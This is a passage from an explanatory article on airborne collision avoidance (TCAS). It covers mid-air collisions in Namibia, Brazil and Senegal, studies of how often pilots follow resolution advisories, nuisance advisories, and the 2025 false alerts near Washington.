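Civil requirements did not cover military aircraft. On 13 September 1997 a German Air Force Tupolev Tu-154M and a US Air Force C-141B transport collided about 65 nautical miles off the coast of Namibia. All 33 people aboard the two aircraft died, according to Aviation Safety Network. Neither aircraft had TCAS. Aviation Week's *USAF Cites Faulty Altitude* reported that US Air Force investigators named the Tupolev's incorrect cruising altitude as the primary cause.

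The US Air Force paid for TCAS only after this accident, according to Code7700's *Case Study C-141 65-9405 & Luftwaffe 74*, an article on a website for pilots. Its author recalls a three-star general asking why an aircraft needed the equipment when it had a pilot with eyes. This is one pilot's recollection rather than an official account of the decision.

### A transponder on standby

On 29 September 2006 a Gol Airlines Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy business jet collided head-on at FL 370 over the Brazilian Amazon. Both aircraft were nearly new and had TCAS II. All 154 people on the 737 died. The Legacy's crew landed their damaged aircraft at an air base, and none of the seven people aboard was hurt. Neither crew had received an alert, seen the other aircraft or tried to avoid it.

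The Legacy was on its delivery flight from the factory near São Paulo to the United States via Manaus. Its flight plan called for FL 370 as far as Brasília, then FL 360, and later FL 380. According to the *Final Report* (2008) by CENIPA, the Brazilian air force's accident investigation centre, controllers passed on a shortened clearance that mentioned only FL 370. The pilots took this to mean they should stay at that level all the way to Manaus. When they passed Brasília, about an hour before the collision, the controller did not tell them to descend and they did not ask.

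About four minutes later the Legacy's transponder stopped replying, probably because one of the pilots had accidentally put it on standby. The 737's TCAS was working but could not track the Legacy without those replies. Standby also shut down the Legacy's own TCAS, which could otherwise have tracked the 737. The NTSB contrasted this with a failure of the TCAS computer alone, in which an aircraft loses its own alerts but others can still detect it. If the transponder had kept replying, both crews should have heard an RA about 35 seconds before the collision.

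TCAS works independently of controllers' judgement, but controllers rely on the same transponder, so they lost information at the same moment. Their screen replaced the transponder's altitude with a rougher estimate from the radar itself, which they were not allowed to use for separation. They should have called the crew to check the altitude and the transponder, but nobody did. A controller going off duty told the next one that the Legacy was at FL 360. The centre began calling the crew almost 25 minutes after the transponder stopped transmitting. By then, the aircraft had flown out of range of the frequency its crew were using.

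In the Legacy's cockpit, each pilot's main display showed "TCAS OFF" in small white letters, and the radio control panels showed "STANDBY". No sound or flashing light accompanied the message, and the pilots did not have to acknowledge it. A fault would have produced an amber message instead. The pilots were using a laptop to work out whether they could land and take off at Manaus, where part of the runway was closed. They did not notice the message for about 55 minutes. Two minutes after the collision, the co-pilot asked whether TCAS was on, and the captain replied that it was off. The transponder signal returned within a minute.

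CENIPA found no fault in the equipment. It suggested that the captain, who had little experience of the aircraft, accidentally changed the transponder setting while looking up fuel figures on the radio panel, but it classed this as undetermined. Two presses of one button would have been enough to change the setting. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA also found that pilots of this family of aircraft could put the transponder on standby by resting a shoe on the footrest below the instrument panel.

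In May 2007, during the investigation, the NTSB asked the FAA to require a sound and a more noticeable visual warning whenever an aircraft's collision avoidance system stopped working, and to make pilots acknowledge the warning. The board's investigators had found messages similar to the Legacy's on several types of airliner.

American and Brazilian investigators agreed on most of the facts but not on their importance. Brazil's CENIPA listed failures by the Legacy's pilots, its operator and the controllers, without ranking them. The NTSB's *U.S. Summary Comments on the Draft Final Report of the Aircraft Accident* attributed the collision to clearances that put both aircraft on the same airway at the same altitude in opposite directions, and treated the loss of TCAS as a contributing factor. It also criticised the controllers' software for automatically replacing the Legacy's cleared level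 on the screen with the level in its flight plan.

Each side had an interest in the answer, because the Legacy's operator was American and the Brazilian air force ran both the investigation centre and air traffic control. The order of events supports the American view on separation, since the Legacy was already at the wrong level for its direction when its transponder stopped. Even so, if both aircraft had had working transponders, the crews would probably have had time to avoid each other.

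Military crews sometimes deliberately switch off their transponders. On 12 December 2025 the crew of a JetBlue airliner climbing away from Curaçao stopped their climb to avoid a US Air Force tanker. The pilot told the controller that the tanker had crossed their path with its transponder off. If so, the airliner's TCAS could not have detected it, and the crew had to rely on seeing it.

### A false altitude

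TCAS cannot independently check the altitude that another aircraft's transponder reports. If that altitude is wrong by 1,000 feet, TCAS miscalculates the vertical gap by the same amount, and it may fail to warn the crew or may advise a manoeuvre towards the other aircraft.

This probably happened over eastern Senegal on 5 September 2015. An HS 125 air ambulance with seven people aboard was flying to Dakar, and a Ceiba Intercontinental Boeing 737 with 112 aboard was coming the other way at FL 350. The air ambulance's crew had confirmed they would stay at FL 340, but the two aircraft collided at FL 350, outside radar coverage. The 737 lost the top of one winglet, the upturned tip of its wing. It flew on for more than three hours, according to the *Rapport final* (2017) of BEA Sénégal, the country's accident investigation bureau. The air ambulance continued past Dakar without answering the radio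 and crashed into the Atlantic almost an hour after the collision. Searchers never found it, and all seven aboard died.

The 737's captain told investigators that the traffic display had shown the other aircraft 1,000 feet above them, at 36,000 feet, although the crew expected it 1,000 feet below. The captain also said that TCAS gave its "Traffic, traffic" alert only after the other aircraft had passed. FlightGlobal reported that the manufacturer examined the 737's unit and found it in working order, with no evidence that it had issued an RA.

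A steady report of 36,000 feet would explain the lack of alerts, because a constant gap of 1,000 feet does not trigger a TA or an RA at that height. If the air ambulance's own TCAS used the same false altitude, it would have calculated the same safe gap.

According to FlightGlobal, the investigators concentrated on a 1,000-foot difference between the altitude the air ambulance's crew stated and the one its transponder sent. But the crew had confirmed 34,000 feet and the 737's display showed 36,000, a difference of 2,000 feet. The air ambulance's recorders sank with it, and the 737 flew on for so long that its cockpit recording was lost.

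Accounts of the findings differ in certainty. *H25B / B738, en-route, south eastern Senegal, 2015*, a summary of the investigation, states that unrepaired altimetry faults prevented TCAS from working. AeroInside's *Ceiba Intercontinental B738 over Senegal on Sep 5th 2015, midair collision* concludes more cautiously that faulty air data may have contributed. FlightGlobal reported that the reason for the missing alert remained unclear, and that Senegal's civil aviation authority disputed whether the alert had been missing. A false altitude is the best available explanation, but it remains unproven.

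The investigators found that the air ambulance's altimeters had given incorrect readings on several earlier occasions. BEA Sénégal attached to its report the aircraft's radar data from 23 July 2015 and an incident report from 31 August, five days before the collision. Controllers with secondary radar can catch some of these errors by comparing the altitude on the screen with the one the pilot reports. This check fails if the same fault affects both the pilot's altimeter and the transponder, because the two altitudes then agree.

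### Small aircraft outside the requirement

Most small aircraft do not have to carry TCAS. On 13 May 2019 two sightseeing floatplanes, a de Havilland Beaver and a larger Otter, collided near Ketchikan, Alaska, killing six of the 16 people aboard. Both pilots had traffic displays, but neither display gave a warning. The NTSB cited the lack of warnings and the limits of see-and-avoid in its probable cause, and asked the FAA to require ADS-B equipment with visual and spoken alerts in busy air tour areas.

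ADS-B In was still optional in January 2026, when the NTSB recommended it, in A-26-31, for every aircraft that flies where ADS-B Out is already compulsory, along with a traffic display and audible alerts. The NTSB then objected to the ALERT Act, a bill before Congress, because it covered only some aircraft and required only that their equipment be "capable" of receiving ADS-B signals. An aircraft could meet that requirement with its receiver switched off.

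ADS-B In would give pilots of small aircraft warnings without the cost of TCAS II. But it depends on the other aircraft's broadcasts, so it would not have revealed a Legacy with its transponder on standby or a military aircraft that was not transmitting.

### Why these collisions cannot give a rate

These five collisions killed 549 people, but they do not show how often TCAS fails to protect an aircraft. Calculating that rate would require counting the close encounters in which an aircraft had no TCAS, a silent transponder or a false altitude, and most of those end harmlessly and unrecorded. If the Gol 737 had been at another level, the Legacy's crew might have landed at Manaus after more than an hour without a transponder, and the flight would not have led to a 266-page investigation report.

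Counting RAs would not fill the gap, because a silent transponder prevents the alert that would be recorded. The five collisions also cannot be treated as one group. India and ICAO had not yet required TCAS when the first happened, the second involved military aircraft, which were exempt, and the floatplanes at Ketchikan were too small to be required to carry it. Only the collisions over Brazil and Senegal involved aircraft with TCAS on board, and two accidents in nine years are too few to show whether the danger is growing or shrinking.

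## What pilots do when an advisory sounds

TCAS is designed around a standard response to an RA, in which the pilot reacts in five seconds and then accelerates the aircraft vertically at a quarter of g. Radar recordings show that many crews respond later or more gently than this, and that some do not respond at all.

It is hard to establish how often pilots fail to follow resolution advisories (RAs). EUROCONTROL's safety study *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) found estimates from 1 to 35 per cent of RAs. The lowest came from IATA, which had searched databases for key words instead of analysing each event. The highest came from data collected in 2011 and counted any wrong vertical speed as a failure to follow the RA. It combined the 21 per cent of RAs in which the vertical speed was inappropriate, the 11 per cent in which the crew did not react and the 3 per cent in which they went the wrong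 way.

### A year of radar recordings over Europe

When TCAS gives an RA, the aircraft's Mode S transponder can report it to radar on the ground. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a EUROCONTROL study, used these reports to examine twelve months of flights over western and central Europe. The data covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,084 encounters with an RA. In 84 per cent of these encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an RA.

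The study excluded RAs shorter than eight seconds, because crews might not have had time to change their vertical speed. Of the remaining 1,176 first RAs, 1,032 could be graded. The other 144 could not, because they only gave vertical speeds to avoid, and the transponder reports did not include those limits.

The study's original method, Method A, compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the RA with the speed the RA required. It has four grades:

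- **Followed:** the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed.
- **Not followed:** the response was too weak.
- **Opposite:** the aircraft was moving vertically in the wrong direction.
- **Excessive:** the aircraft had exceeded the required vertical speed.

By this method, crews followed 38 per cent of RAs, the figure OPSGROUP reported. Their responses were too weak in 24 per cent of cases, opposite to the RA in 34 per cent and excessive in 4 per cent.

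Method A's eight-second limit is strict. A pilot in level flight who makes the standard response to "Climb, climb" needs 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute, and passes only because the method allows a margin of 300 feet a minute. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when its crew hear "Level off, level off" would still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute after eight seconds of the standard response. Method A can count this as an opposite response, even though the pilot responded correctly.

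After experts raised this concern, EUROCONTROL added Method B in 2021. It calculates what vertical speed the aircraft could have reached by then, given what it was doing when the RA sounded. For a climb RA, the crew are following it at eight seconds if they exceed 1,200 feet a minute or this value, whichever is lower:

v + (3 × 483) − 300

Here v is the vertical speed at the time of the RA, in feet a minute. The standard acceleration adds 483 feet a minute every second, and three seconds remain after the five-second reaction time. The 300 allows for errors in the radar data. An aircraft that was descending at 1,000 feet a minute therefore needs to be climbing at only about 150 feet a minute. Under Method B, a response counts as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed by more than 300 feet a minute in the wrong direction.

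The two methods give these results at eight seconds:

| First RA | Number | Followed (A) | Opposite (A) | Followed (B) | Weak (B) | No response (B) | Opposite (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 42% | 63% | 28% | 4% | Under 1% |
| All three | 1,029 | 38% | 34% | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% |

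The methods' results differ most for opposite responses. IFALPA and IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international pilots' and controllers' federations, repeated the 34 per cent figure as the share of crews who had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, an article on the study's first edition, described the opposite responses to "Level off" as cases in which crews had increased their vertical speed. The latest edition does not support this. It found that most of the "Level off" cases were crews who had levelled off late. By Method B, only one crew in 759 had clearly gone the wrong way.

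By both methods, only a fifth to a third of crews were following climb and descend RAs after eight seconds. By Method B, about a quarter had either not responded measurably or made things worse. Among all RAs that lasted at least 12 seconds, the share followed under Method A rose from 38 to 55 per cent, but nearly all of the improvement was in Level Off RAs. By both methods, crews were still following only 21 per cent of climb RAs and 31 per cent of descend RAs at 12 seconds.

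Crews in level flight responded worst. Of 38 who received an RA to climb or descend, only two were following it after eight seconds, and 24 had not responded. Airline crews did better than business jet crews (59 per cent against 40 per cent by Method B), but the authors found no clear difference between aircraft registered in Europe and those registered elsewhere.

The study also found that crews mishandled more than half of the RAs that strengthened or reversed earlier advice. Poor responses to these RAs would be especially dangerous, but the finding is based on only 29 RAs, and only six of those were reversals or calls to increase a climb.

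### What the radar could have missed

Some crews who promptly began a gentle manoeuvre may appear in the radar data to have done nothing. The tracking software updates every four seconds and smooths the data, so its estimate of vertical speed can lag behind the aircraft's actual rate. Method B also counts any change of up to 300 feet a minute as no response. But a climb or descend RA requires 1,500 feet a minute, so a response too small for the radar to detect is usually also too small to comply with the RA.

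Another timing error makes crews look quicker than they were. An RA may have started up to four seconds before the radar received the report, so some crews may have had nearly 12 seconds to respond before the first check. Prompt responses may also have ended some RAs early, removing those crews from the 12-second results, but the data for climb RAs show little sign of this. Of the 57 climb RAs that ended between the two checks, crews had been following 28 per cent at eight seconds, compared with 31 per cent of those that continued.

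It is much harder to tell from radar whether safety suffered. Many Level Off RAs occur when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards a level 1,000 feet from another aircraft, where it would have levelled off anyway. One crew levelled off more than 20 seconds after the RA, and the two aircraft still passed 952 feet apart.

Michalski and Drozdowski therefore looked separately at encounters in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. By Method B, crews who followed a climb RA passed the other aircraft with an average vertical gap of 625 feet, compared with 297 feet for those who did not respond. For descend RAs, the averages were 393 and 250 feet. They concluded that compliance improves safety. This is probably right, but only seven crews in the comparison had followed their RAs, and the encounters in which pilots chose not to respond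 may have differed in other ways.

Incident investigations give clearer examples of harm. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 serious losses of separation between aircraft en route. In two of the seven most serious, a crew had not followed an RA, and only luck prevented a collision. These cases cannot show how much non-compliance adds to the overall risk. Researchers estimate that increase with simulated encounters.

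### American records and a model of pilot response

The FAA has recorded resolution advisories (RAs) since 2008 through a network of 21 radars, nearly all of them around large airports. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analysed 80,955 recordings in which the first RA was to climb or descend. Crews responded in 56 per cent of them. When approaches to parallel runways were excluded, crews responded to 58 per cent of climb RAs and 69 per cent of descend RAs.

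These rates are well above the European ones, but the test was much easier to pass. A crew counted as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. An aircraft that was already descending could pass the test for a descend RA even if its pilots did nothing. This probably explains why the model's estimated chance of a response is 99.98 per cent for one kind of descend RA on a parallel approach, when the aircraft is descending to land.

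The authors built a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of events depend on one another, to estimate how likely a crew is to respond in a particular encounter. The strongest influences were whether the RA required the aircraft to change from climbing to descending or the reverse, and whether the aircraft was on a parallel approach. Crews responded to 29 per cent of RAs that required such a change, but to only 7 per cent when the aircraft was also on a parallel approach.

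Nearly all of those RAs were to climb, which would have meant abandoning the landing, and the pilots could often see the other aircraft. Londner and Moss therefore cautioned that a lack of response does not necessarily compromise safety. But when they applied the model to simulated encounters, pilots were generally less likely to respond where the risk of collision was higher, so using an average response rate made TCAS look more effective than it was.

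### The reasons pilots give

The American recordings did not include controllers' instructions, and neither radar study could show what the pilots were thinking. EUROCONTROL surveyed pilots directly, with IATA's support. Of the 3,800 who took part, 1,387 had received an RA in the previous five years. About 15 per cent of those who went on to describe their experience had failed to follow at least one RA, or had not followed it precisely. EUROCONTROL estimated from their answers that crews did not follow about 11 per cent of RAs. This is far below the radar figures, perhaps because pilots who respond a little late or too gently may still think they followed the RA. Some may also have been reluctant to admit breaking the rules.

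Among 131 reasons for not following an RA, the most common were:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Saw the other aircraft or avoided it by eye | 45% |
| RA ended before the crew could respond | 15% |
| Too close to the ground | 11% |
| Did not trust TCAS | 5% |
| Parallel approach or closely spaced runways | 5% |
| Controller's contrary instruction | 4% |

Some of these reasons are legitimate, such as being too close to the ground. Seeing the other aircraft is a poor reason, because pilots misjudge height. In one incident, the pilot of a regional jet on approach saw an ultralight, thought it was higher than him, and descended despite an RA to climb. The ultralight was 200 feet below him when the RA sounded, and the two aircraft passed 0.07 nautical miles apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

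In the survey, 46 per cent of the RAs that pilots did not follow occurred below 3,000 feet, compared with 14 per cent of those they followed. Other aircraft are often easier to see at low altitude, which fits the reason most pilots gave. But seeing the other aircraft cannot be the whole explanation, because in the European radar study, crews above FL 290 followed only four of 28 climb RAs by Method A, although aircraft there close faster and are harder to see in time.

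Surprise may account for some of the rest. Drozdowski and Michalski calculated that an RA occurred once every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every eight years. Pilots mostly practise in simulators, where instructors often warn them that an RA is coming. Of the pilots who had not followed an RA, 59 per cent said their instructors gave such warnings, compared with 46 per cent of those who had followed one. EUROCONTROL suggested that unannounced exercises prepare pilots better, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

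Only about 30 per cent of pilots had also practised, in training, RAs that take an aircraft through the other's altitude. The crew of a Boeing 777 received such an RA near an airport, telling them to descend, while a small jet was climbing towards them from below. The captain feared that descending would bring them closer to the jet, so the crew levelled off instead. The aircraft passed half a nautical mile apart horizontally and 100 to 200 feet apart vertically.

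Few pilots blamed a controller's instruction, but following one instead of an RA can have severe consequences. In another incident, a controller told the crew of a business jet to descend when their RA was to climb. They did not report the RA and read back two instructions that contradicted it. The controller then realised that TCAS must be giving advice and told them to follow it. Six seconds later, the jet and an Airbus A319 passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally. Both aircraft were descending, like the two that collided over Überlingen. TCAS reversed the A319's advice only as the aircraft crossed.

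### From "Adjust vertical speed" to "Level off"

Some crews went the wrong way because they misunderstood "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which version 7.1 replaced with "Level off, level off". The old call could require them to reduce their climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or zero feet a minute, and they had to read the right rate from the coloured bands on their instruments. These RAs made up as much as two-thirds of the total, so crews had many chances to make the mistake.

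When the RA allowed a slower climb, even crews who read the instrument correctly sometimes kept climbing through the level the controller had assigned, which could set off an RA with an aircraft above. The new call always means zero vertical speed, and pilots level off on every flight.

The radar study suggests that the new wording largely solved the first problem. By Method B, almost no crew moved further in the wrong direction after "Level off". This result assumes that every aircraft had version 7.1, as European rules required. No equally detailed results are available for the old wording, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Pilots may still respond late to the new call. Many in the industry believe that pilots wait until they reach a normal flight level before levelling off, but the RA requires them to level off immediately.

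### Flights without full protection

Some crews could not have received an RA. Michalski and Drozdowski also examined 122,068 airline flights over two weeks for reports of whether TCAS was working and which mode it was in. On 1,715 flights (1.4 per cent), TCAS was out of service, switched off or not installed. Most European aircraft may fly with a broken TCAS for up to ten calendar days, but only three in German airspace. Fourteen aircraft reported TCAS out of service on all 14 days.

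On another 696 flights (0.6 per cent), TCAS was set to give only traffic advisories for at least five minutes at or above FL 100. Crews may use this setting after certain failures, such as the loss of an engine, but the authors believed that most had selected it by mistake. The mistake is easy to miss because other aircraft still appear on the display. Another aircraft's TCAS treats an aircraft with this setting as if it had no TCAS and cannot coordinate an RA with it. When aircraft reported the setting for several days, the authors thought a technical fault was more likely.

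The flights set to TA-only accounted for 0.1 per cent of flight hours. This gap in protection is a smaller problem than crews responding weakly or late, but a crew who have chosen the wrong setting may not know they have lost that protection.

### Checking responses with flight data

Airlines can examine their own crews' responses much more closely than radar allows, because recorders on the aircraft capture details that ground systems do not receive. In the third edition of their guide to this monitoring, *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), IATA and EUROCONTROL tell airlines to check whether the crew reported the RA, whether their response was quick and strong enough, and whether anyone reviewed the flight data. The radar study had taken Method A from this guidance. The third edition also includes Method B, and a spreadsheet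 tool lets airlines score responses with either method.

Monitoring can help an airline find crews who need more training, but it does not correct a poor response during an encounter. The only cockpit safeguard EUROCONTROL identified against a poor response was equipment that lets the autopilot fly the resolution advisory or guides the pilot through it.

Airline data could also help show which of the two methods is more accurate, but airlines rarely share their results, partly for commercial and legal reasons. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary revised in March 2025, still used the figures from the 2022 edition and called for research with airborne data. Those figures all come from one year of flights before October 2020, so they cannot show whether pilots have responded better since the federations' reminder and the new guidance.

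## Unnecessary advisories and the new conflicts they can cause

Some of the RAs that crews ignore are unnecessary. A false advisory warns of an aircraft that does not exist, while a nuisance advisory warns of a real one that would have passed safely anyway. ICAO calls a nuisance advisory an "unnecessary RA" and counts it as correct behaviour by TCAS, because the encounter met the criteria for an alert. Any RA, necessary or not, can also lead to an induced conflict, which is a danger that would not have arisen without the advisory. For example, a crew may climb away from one aircraft and towards another.

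### Levelling off 1,000 feet from another aircraft

A nuisance advisory typically occurs when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards a level 1,000 feet from other traffic. EUROCONTROL's *Not so fast…* (2012), a bulletin for pilots and controllers, describes an Airbus A300 descending at 4,000 feet a minute towards its assigned level, FL 180, while a Fokker F27 flew level at FL 170 on a crossing track. As the A300 passed FL 190, it was 1,000 feet, or 15 seconds, from its assigned level. It was also 2,000 feet above the F27, so its vertical tau was 30 seconds, the RA threshold at that altitude. TCAS issued an RA to slow the descent to 2,000 feet a minute. The crew complied and heard "Clear of conflict" at FL 183. The A300 stayed within its clearance, and the F27 received no RA.

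The same arithmetic gives the speed at which such RAs begin. An aircraft that holds its vertical speed until it is 1,000 feet from the other aircraft's level has a vertical tau of 60,000 divided by that speed in feet a minute. To stay above 30 seconds, it must climb or descend at less than 2,000 feet a minute. Żmudzińska (2015), in *Faster is not always better*, simulated climbs towards a level aircraft and found slightly higher limits, because a real aircraft starts slowing before it reaches its level. These are the fastest climbs that caused no RA when the aircraft slowed at 0.2 g:

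| Altitude | Simple calculation (feet a minute) | Simulation, ordinary level-off | Simulation, slowed to 1,500 for last 1,000 feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FL 50–100 | 2,400 | 2,800 | 8,000 |
| FL 100–200 | 2,000 | 2,200 | 4,950 |
| FL 200–420 | 1,700 | 1,800 | 3,900 |

TCAS has to issue its advisory before it is clear whether the aircraft will level off. If the A300 had flown through FL 180 without slowing, it would have reached the F27's level 15 seconds later, and its pilots might have needed five of those seconds to react.

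When an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast, reducing its vertical speed may no longer leave enough room. TCAS may then issue an RA to keep climbing or descending through the other aircraft's altitude. EUROCONTROL considers these RAs rare but particularly disruptive, because the aircraft end up in the opposite vertical order from the one the controller planned.

### Visual traffic and parallel runways

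American controllers often keep an airliner only 500 feet above or below an aircraft flying under visual rules. TCAS uses a height limit of at least 600 feet for an RA, so even two aircraft in level flight can trigger one if they pass close enough horizontally. The designers expected this and intended TCAS to respond with "Monitor vertical speed", which tells the crew not to climb or not to descend but does not require them to change their flight path. At 500 feet, a sudden climb or descent by either aircraft would leave little time to react.

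Similar encounters occur around smaller airports, where jets often circle to land at 1,500 feet above the ground and piston aircraft at 1,000. Pilots keeping apart by eye may also pass closer horizontally than TCAS allows. TCAS has no information about whether a pilot can see the other aircraft.

Parallel approaches bring aircraft close together for several minutes. At altitudes between 2,350 and 5,000 feet, the distance threshold for a resolution advisory (RA), called DMOD, is 0.35 nautical miles, or about 2,100 feet. Aircraft flying side by side towards runways less than 2,100 feet apart are already within that threshold, so whether they get an RA depends mainly on the height difference between them.

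Aircraft can also get an RA on approaches that are farther apart. *ACAS RAs during Parallel Approaches* explains that two aircraft may briefly converge as they turn towards their runways. If they then stay close together, TCAS may continue to treat them as converging, and it gives an RA if the height difference becomes too small. At least one crew would then have to abandon the approach. This is rare because it only happens when the aircraft turn at about the same time and neither is far ahead of the other.

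### How often RAs occur

Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 RAs that radars recorded around Boston, Philadelphia, New York and Dallas and in Southern California in 2008 and 2009. They sorted the encounters by the aircraft's flight paths and by the height difference at closest approach:

| Airspace | 500-foot spacing | 1,000-foot level-offs | Other |
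|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 7% | 27% |
| Above 18,000 feet (Class A) | 0% | 71% | 29% |
| Around the busiest airports (Class B) | 67% | 10% | 22% |
| Other controlled airspace (Class E) | 70% | 3% | 27% |

Approaches to closely spaced parallel runways produced about 16 per cent of the RAs around the busiest airports, including most of those in the "other" group there.

Nearly three-quarters of all the RAs therefore occurred in encounters consistent with normal spacing. Some of these encounters may still have been dangerous, because the classification did not use the controllers' instructions and a crew's response to the RA could have produced a gap of 500 feet. Most of the advice was mild. Only 15 per cent of the RAs in the 500-foot and 1,000-foot groups told a crew to climb or descend. In 97 per cent of the 1,000-foot level-off encounters where both aircraft had TCAS, only the aircraft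 levelling off received an RA.

Using European monitoring data, Drozdowski (2021) counted 1,242 valid RAs in 9.02 million flight hours, or one every 7,259 hours, in *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)*. He and Michalski had published a slightly higher rate the year before, one every 6,567 hours. In figures from several airlines, short- and medium-haul aircraft had one RA every 2,475 to 3,603 flights. Long-haul aircraft had about one every 1,050 flights.

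In the European data, 64 per cent of first RAs were "Level off". Of the aircraft whose vertical speed was known, 72 per cent were climbing or descending at more than 1,500 feet a minute eight seconds before these RAs. Żmudzińska attributed about 40 per cent of all RAs to high vertical speeds.

The aircraft passed more than 1,000 feet apart vertically in 707 of the 1,072 European encounters. They passed within 400 feet vertically and one nautical mile horizontally in only 38. Some of the aircraft were farther apart only because their crews had responded to resolution advisories, so these figures do not show that the other advisories were unnecessary.

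Radar networks also receive false reports of RAs. EUROCONTROL's *EVAIR Safety Bulletin No 9*, a summary of incident data, reports that 13 European radars recorded 21,496 events with erroneous RA messages and 5,547 with valid ones in 2011. Some aircraft reported RAs continuously because of faults in their equipment. Researchers have to remove the erroneous messages before calculating how often RAs occur. A third of the valid RAs occurred between 1,000 and 3,000 feet, mostly because of visual traffic below controlled airspace.

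### How a response can create a new conflict

A nuisance advisory can become dangerous when a crew respond incorrectly. In another case from EUROCONTROL's 2012 bulletin, a Boeing 747 was climbing to FL 260 while a Fokker 100 descended towards it on the opposite track, to level off at FL 270. The controller had told the 747's crew about the other aircraft. As the 747 passed FL 252, TCAS issued the old call, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which meant that the crew should slow their climb to 1,000 feet a minute. The pilot climbed faster instead, went through the assigned level and eventually reached FL 275. The aircraft passed 350 feet apart, although they would have been 1,000 feet apart if both had levelled off as planned.

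The newer call has not prevented all such mistakes. EUROCONTROL's *Level Off RA not followed* (2022) describes two aircraft with version 7.1 that were approaching adjacent levels on crossing tracks. Both received "Level off", but one crew manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

A crew's failure to respond to an RA can also move another aircraft off its level. A Learjet was climbing at about 5,000 feet a minute towards FL 120, below a BAe 146 at FL 130. The Learjet's crew barely reduced their rate of climb after their RA, so the BAe 146 received an RA to climb and rose 500 feet. EUROCONTROL warned that this could have caused a conflict with other traffic, but did not report one.

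The EVAIR bulletin describes an encounter in which a third aircraft did become involved. One aircraft was flying between two others, which controllers had cleared to levels 2,000 feet apart. The lowest aircraft appears to have hit turbulence and risen. All three aircraft received RAs, and the first RA for the middle aircraft was to climb. Its crew later reported another aircraft 500 feet below them, but the lowest aircraft was more than 1,500 feet below and the highest was 500 feet above. The middle aircraft had therefore probably climbed about 500 feet away from the lowest aircraft and towards the highest. In a simulation of the encounter, TCAS changed the middle aircraft's RA from a climb to a limit on climbing after eight seconds. Five seconds later, it issued a climb RA to the highest aircraft.

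Such chains appear to be rare. Drozdowski found no encounter in which one aircraft received RAs against two others at once. This count could miss a conflict that began after the first had ended.

An excessive response makes a further conflict more likely. At the usual 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft climbs 500 feet in 20 seconds, half the distance to the next level. At 3,000 feet a minute, it climbs the full 1,000 feet and reaches any traffic at that level. TCAS normally calls "Level off" once the first two aircraft are far enough apart, but an aircraft climbing twice as fast travels farther before it can level off. The EVAIR bulletin classed 8 per cent of responses to RAs that stayed the same for at least ten seconds as excessive in 2011.

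Harsh manoeuvres can also injure people on board. A standard response to an RA accelerates the aircraft at a quarter of g for about three seconds, so people feel 25 per cent heavier or lighter. An unbelted passenger rises from the seat only if the aircraft accelerates downwards at more than 1 g, four times the acceleration of a standard response. The injuries over Japan in 2001 came from a manoeuvre that harsh, but the 747's captain was flying against his RA, so they don't show that following an RA correctly is dangerous.

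### False alerts near Washington in March 2025

In early March 2025, TCAS on several aircraft near Reagan National Airport warned of traffic that did not exist. In a letter dated 14 April, U.S. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson reported a total of ten RAs and three abandoned approaches, and said Coast Guard aircraft were among those affected (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

At a hearing on 27 March, Senator Ted Cruz blamed the Secret Service and the Navy for the false TCAS alerts. He said they had been testing anti-drone equipment on a frequency similar to the one TCAS uses, despite a warning from the FAA (Fortune, 2025). The FAA confirmed that it had given this warning (Flying, *Cruz Reveals Cause of False Traffic Alerts*). The Secret Service denied involvement (Flying, *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*).

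According to the House letter, the FAA analysed radio signals and traced the alerts to Secret Service equipment at a nearby military site. The FAA had approved the equipment but found that the Secret Service had used it outside the agreed limits and without notice. The FAA's measurements are better evidence than a general denial, although the letter gives only a second-hand account of them. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Secret Service, had opened its own investigation by then.

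Pilots find it hard to tell such an alert from a real one. There may be aircraft nearby that they haven't seen, so the safest course is still to follow the RA, even if this means abandoning a landing.

### Reducing unnecessary RAs

The simplest remedy for level-off RAs is to slow the climb or descent earlier. In November 2008 ICAO recommended that crews climb or descend at less than 1,500 feet a minute in the last 1,000 feet before their assigned level if they know of another aircraft near an adjacent level. Żmudzińska's simulations show that this should work well, but EUROCONTROL found no significant change in the number of these RAs by 2012.

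One major European airline went further and told its crews to fly the last 1,000 feet at no more than 1,000 feet a minute every time. Its level-off RAs fell by a factor of ten, according to Żmudzińska. The lower speed probably explains little of this, because in the simulations aircraft could climb only slightly faster under the airline's rule than under ICAO's before an RA occurred. The drop more likely came from crews slowing down on every flight, without first having to notice other traffic. The last 1,000 feet takes at least a minute under the airline's rule, compared with 40 seconds at 1,500 feet a minute.

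Reducing vertical speed can conflict with a controller's plan. In one case EUROCONTROL describes, a controller told an A321's crew to descend at 1,000 feet a minute or more, so that the A321 would be below two crossing aircraft before it came too close to them horizontally. If it had descended more slowly, it could have lost separation from them. ICAO's recommendation to reduce vertical speed therefore does not apply when a controller has specified a different one.

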